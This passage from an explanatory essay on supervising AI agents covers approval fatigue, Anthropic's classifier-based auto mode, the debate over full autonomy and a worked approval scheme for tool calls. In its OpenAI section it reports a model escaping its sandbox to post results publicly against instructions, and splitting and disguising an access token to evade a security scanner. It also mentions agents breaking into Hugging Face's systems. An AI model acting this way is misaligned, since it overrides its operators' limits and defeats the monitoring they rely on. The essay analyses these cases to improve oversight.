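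That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety monitoring. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to give the agent technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. These figures do not measure how many dangerous actions experienced users would catch.

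The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty but, like a Level 3 alert, they don't address errors it hasn't detected.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which constant permission requests lead people to stop paying close attention. Some users respond by switching the requests off. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

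### Replacing the approver with software

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a second AI system to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The table shows how many of these commands each method blocked.

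| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent and the software caught 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Requiring both to approve would have raised the total blocked from 937 to only 943, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed.

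Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose. An engineer guarding her company's database might read more carefully than they did. The comparison also omits false alarms, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the software.

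The field data support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

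Claude Code's auto mode, which skips routine approvals by the user, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

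### Where the driving comparison fails

A robotaxi company can list the streets its cars may use, but an agent that can browse the web and write code has no such natural boundary. Its operational domain is whatever the software around it permits, so the boundary is only as reliable as that software. Two users may also give the agent completely different work on the same day, so a test on one company's files is poor evidence of how it will perform on another's.

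The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise it constantly from inside, while one person can run many agents and check their work later. Eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to leave the agent working and do something else. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, leave research agents running overnight and review the finished code in the morning.

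Agents are easier to supervise than cars in one respect, because their mistakes are often easier to undo than a collision. A programmer can restore an old version of a file in seconds, and an agent that stops halfway through a task usually does no harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately, so the estimate can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Even a low share can still add up to many irreversible actions when agents make a large number of calls.

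Carmakers also update their software, but a new model can change everything about how an agent works, including the kinds of mistakes it makes. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change of model, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This is sensible, but the certifier would have to work very quickly for a company that changes its tools every week.

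### The argument over full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define such agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risk grows as people hand over more control. At lower levels, a developer decides which functions the agent can use and can leave out any that send data to strangers. An agent that writes new functions can create a security breach the developer didn't foresee. Errors also compound over many steps, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use every account it has access to.

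They find no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents with reliable overrides and limits that the agent cannot change. As a warning, they describe a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

The example supports human control when people have independent evidence. It gives much weaker support for relying on a user who clicks "approve" after reading only the agent's description of its own action. Feng and colleagues also accept that an observer-level agent may be justified if it works in a closed environment, or if developers can show that human involvement makes the result worse. The radiologist experiments suggest that this can happen.

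Supporters of full autonomy hope it could offset human error or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues cite these hopes but reply that even a very advanced system should remain under some human control. A company could stop asking for approvals and still keep some control through an off switch, a spending limit and a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach). Ordinary coding agents already write and run new code, so the practical dispute is mostly about whether those limits work.

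The case for granting autonomy one type of action at a time is that the same agent does both trivial and dangerous things. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, a good record in drafting emails doesn't qualify an agent to send payments. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, the authority to act and how far the damage from an error could spread. A single high score puts the whole agent in the highest risk tier, so 11 harmless features can't hide a dangerous one. But an agent that reads files all day and sends one irreversible email gets the same tier as one that makes irreversible payments all day. Classifying each action instead of the whole agent avoids this problem.

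Anthropic argues against laws that require a person to approve every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports it. The strength of the argument depends on how well other safeguards replace the approvals.

### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an actual demotion. The company had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored internal use. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

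In one test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, got out and submitted its result publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

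In another case, a security scanner detected an access token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a person approving them one at a time might have allowed them all. The driver of a Level 2 car has to catch its mistakes, but the car doesn't try to evade his supervision.

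OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and made its work easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

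The pause worked as a demotion should, because OpenAI found the problem while few people were using the model and brought it back with more supervision. The evidence that the new safeguards are good enough is weaker. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it tested the safeguards by replaying situations it already knew about. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. Waymo grades a fault by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and by that standard this miss might have ranked higher. Users can also dismiss the monitor's warning and let the session continue, so they could start approving out of habit again.

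In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment further. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so it isn't direct evidence about the monitor on the long-running model, but it is a good reason not to rely on a few weeks without an incident.

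### Sorting 1,000 tool calls

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's website, answers routine customer questions, and makes 1,000 tool calls a day. If Anthropic's estimate applies, eight of those calls are irreversible. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

| Tool call | Number per day | Can staff undo it? | Cost of an error | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and running tests in a sandbox | 800 | Nothing to undo | Very low | Neither approval nor review |
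| Editing a private copy of the website's code | 150 | Yes | Very low until release | Neither approval nor review |
| Changing product descriptions | 38 | Yes | Low | Review the same day |
| Emailing customers about deliveries | 6 | No | Low | Review the same day |
| Releasing code to the live checkout page | 4 | Yes, but the shop loses sales meanwhile | High | Approval |
| Paying suppliers or permanently deleting records | 2 | No | High | Approval |

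Six calls need approval, 44 need later review and 950 need neither. Sorting the calls by reversibility alone would have given a worse result, because a wrong delivery date is irreversible but does little harm, while a broken checkout page is reversible but does a lot of harm. The 150 code edits need no separate review because the approver reads the finished change before its release.

Approving all 1,000 calls at ten seconds each would take almost three hours a day. Spending five minutes on each of the six approvals and 30 seconds on each of the 44 reviews takes 52 minutes, and the serious decisions get far more attention.

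But a short list doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose one in 100 of the calls that need approval is seriously wrong, or 15 in a year of 250 working days. A person who catches 17 per cent, like Anthropic's testers early in a session, lets about 12 through, while software that catches 89 per cent lets through fewer than two. Adding the person after the software is worthwhile only if he does much better than the testers did on the commands it missed. He might do so with five minutes for each decision, and the shop can find out by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request.

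The shop can also reduce the harm from errors. It can hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, keep deleted records for 30 days and cap payments at £500 a day. Deletions would then be reversible, so staff could review them afterwards.

The shop should enforce the rows through permissions rather than let the agent decide which row a call belongs in. If the agent has read-only access to customer records, for example, a call labelled as reading cannot delete them. The shop also needs a monitor that looks at the whole day's activity, because calls that look harmless individually can be harmful together, as with the split token. Staff could check 20 of the 950 unsupervised calls at random each day. But even if they found no misplaced call in 250 days, by the zero-event rule there could still be as many as about one every two days, so sampling can't replace the permissions.

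With ten such agents, the shop would have 60 approvals a day. After 50 requests in a single session, Anthropic's testers caught only 5 per cent, so the shop should divide the approvals between more than one person or spread them over the day.

When the supplier releases a new model, the old model's record is only weak evidence of how the new one will perform. The shop should go back to approving product descriptions and customer emails in advance for the first 300 calls, which takes one agent about a week. If a careful reviewer finds no serious errors, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the new model's serious error rate is below 1 per cent on that mix of work.
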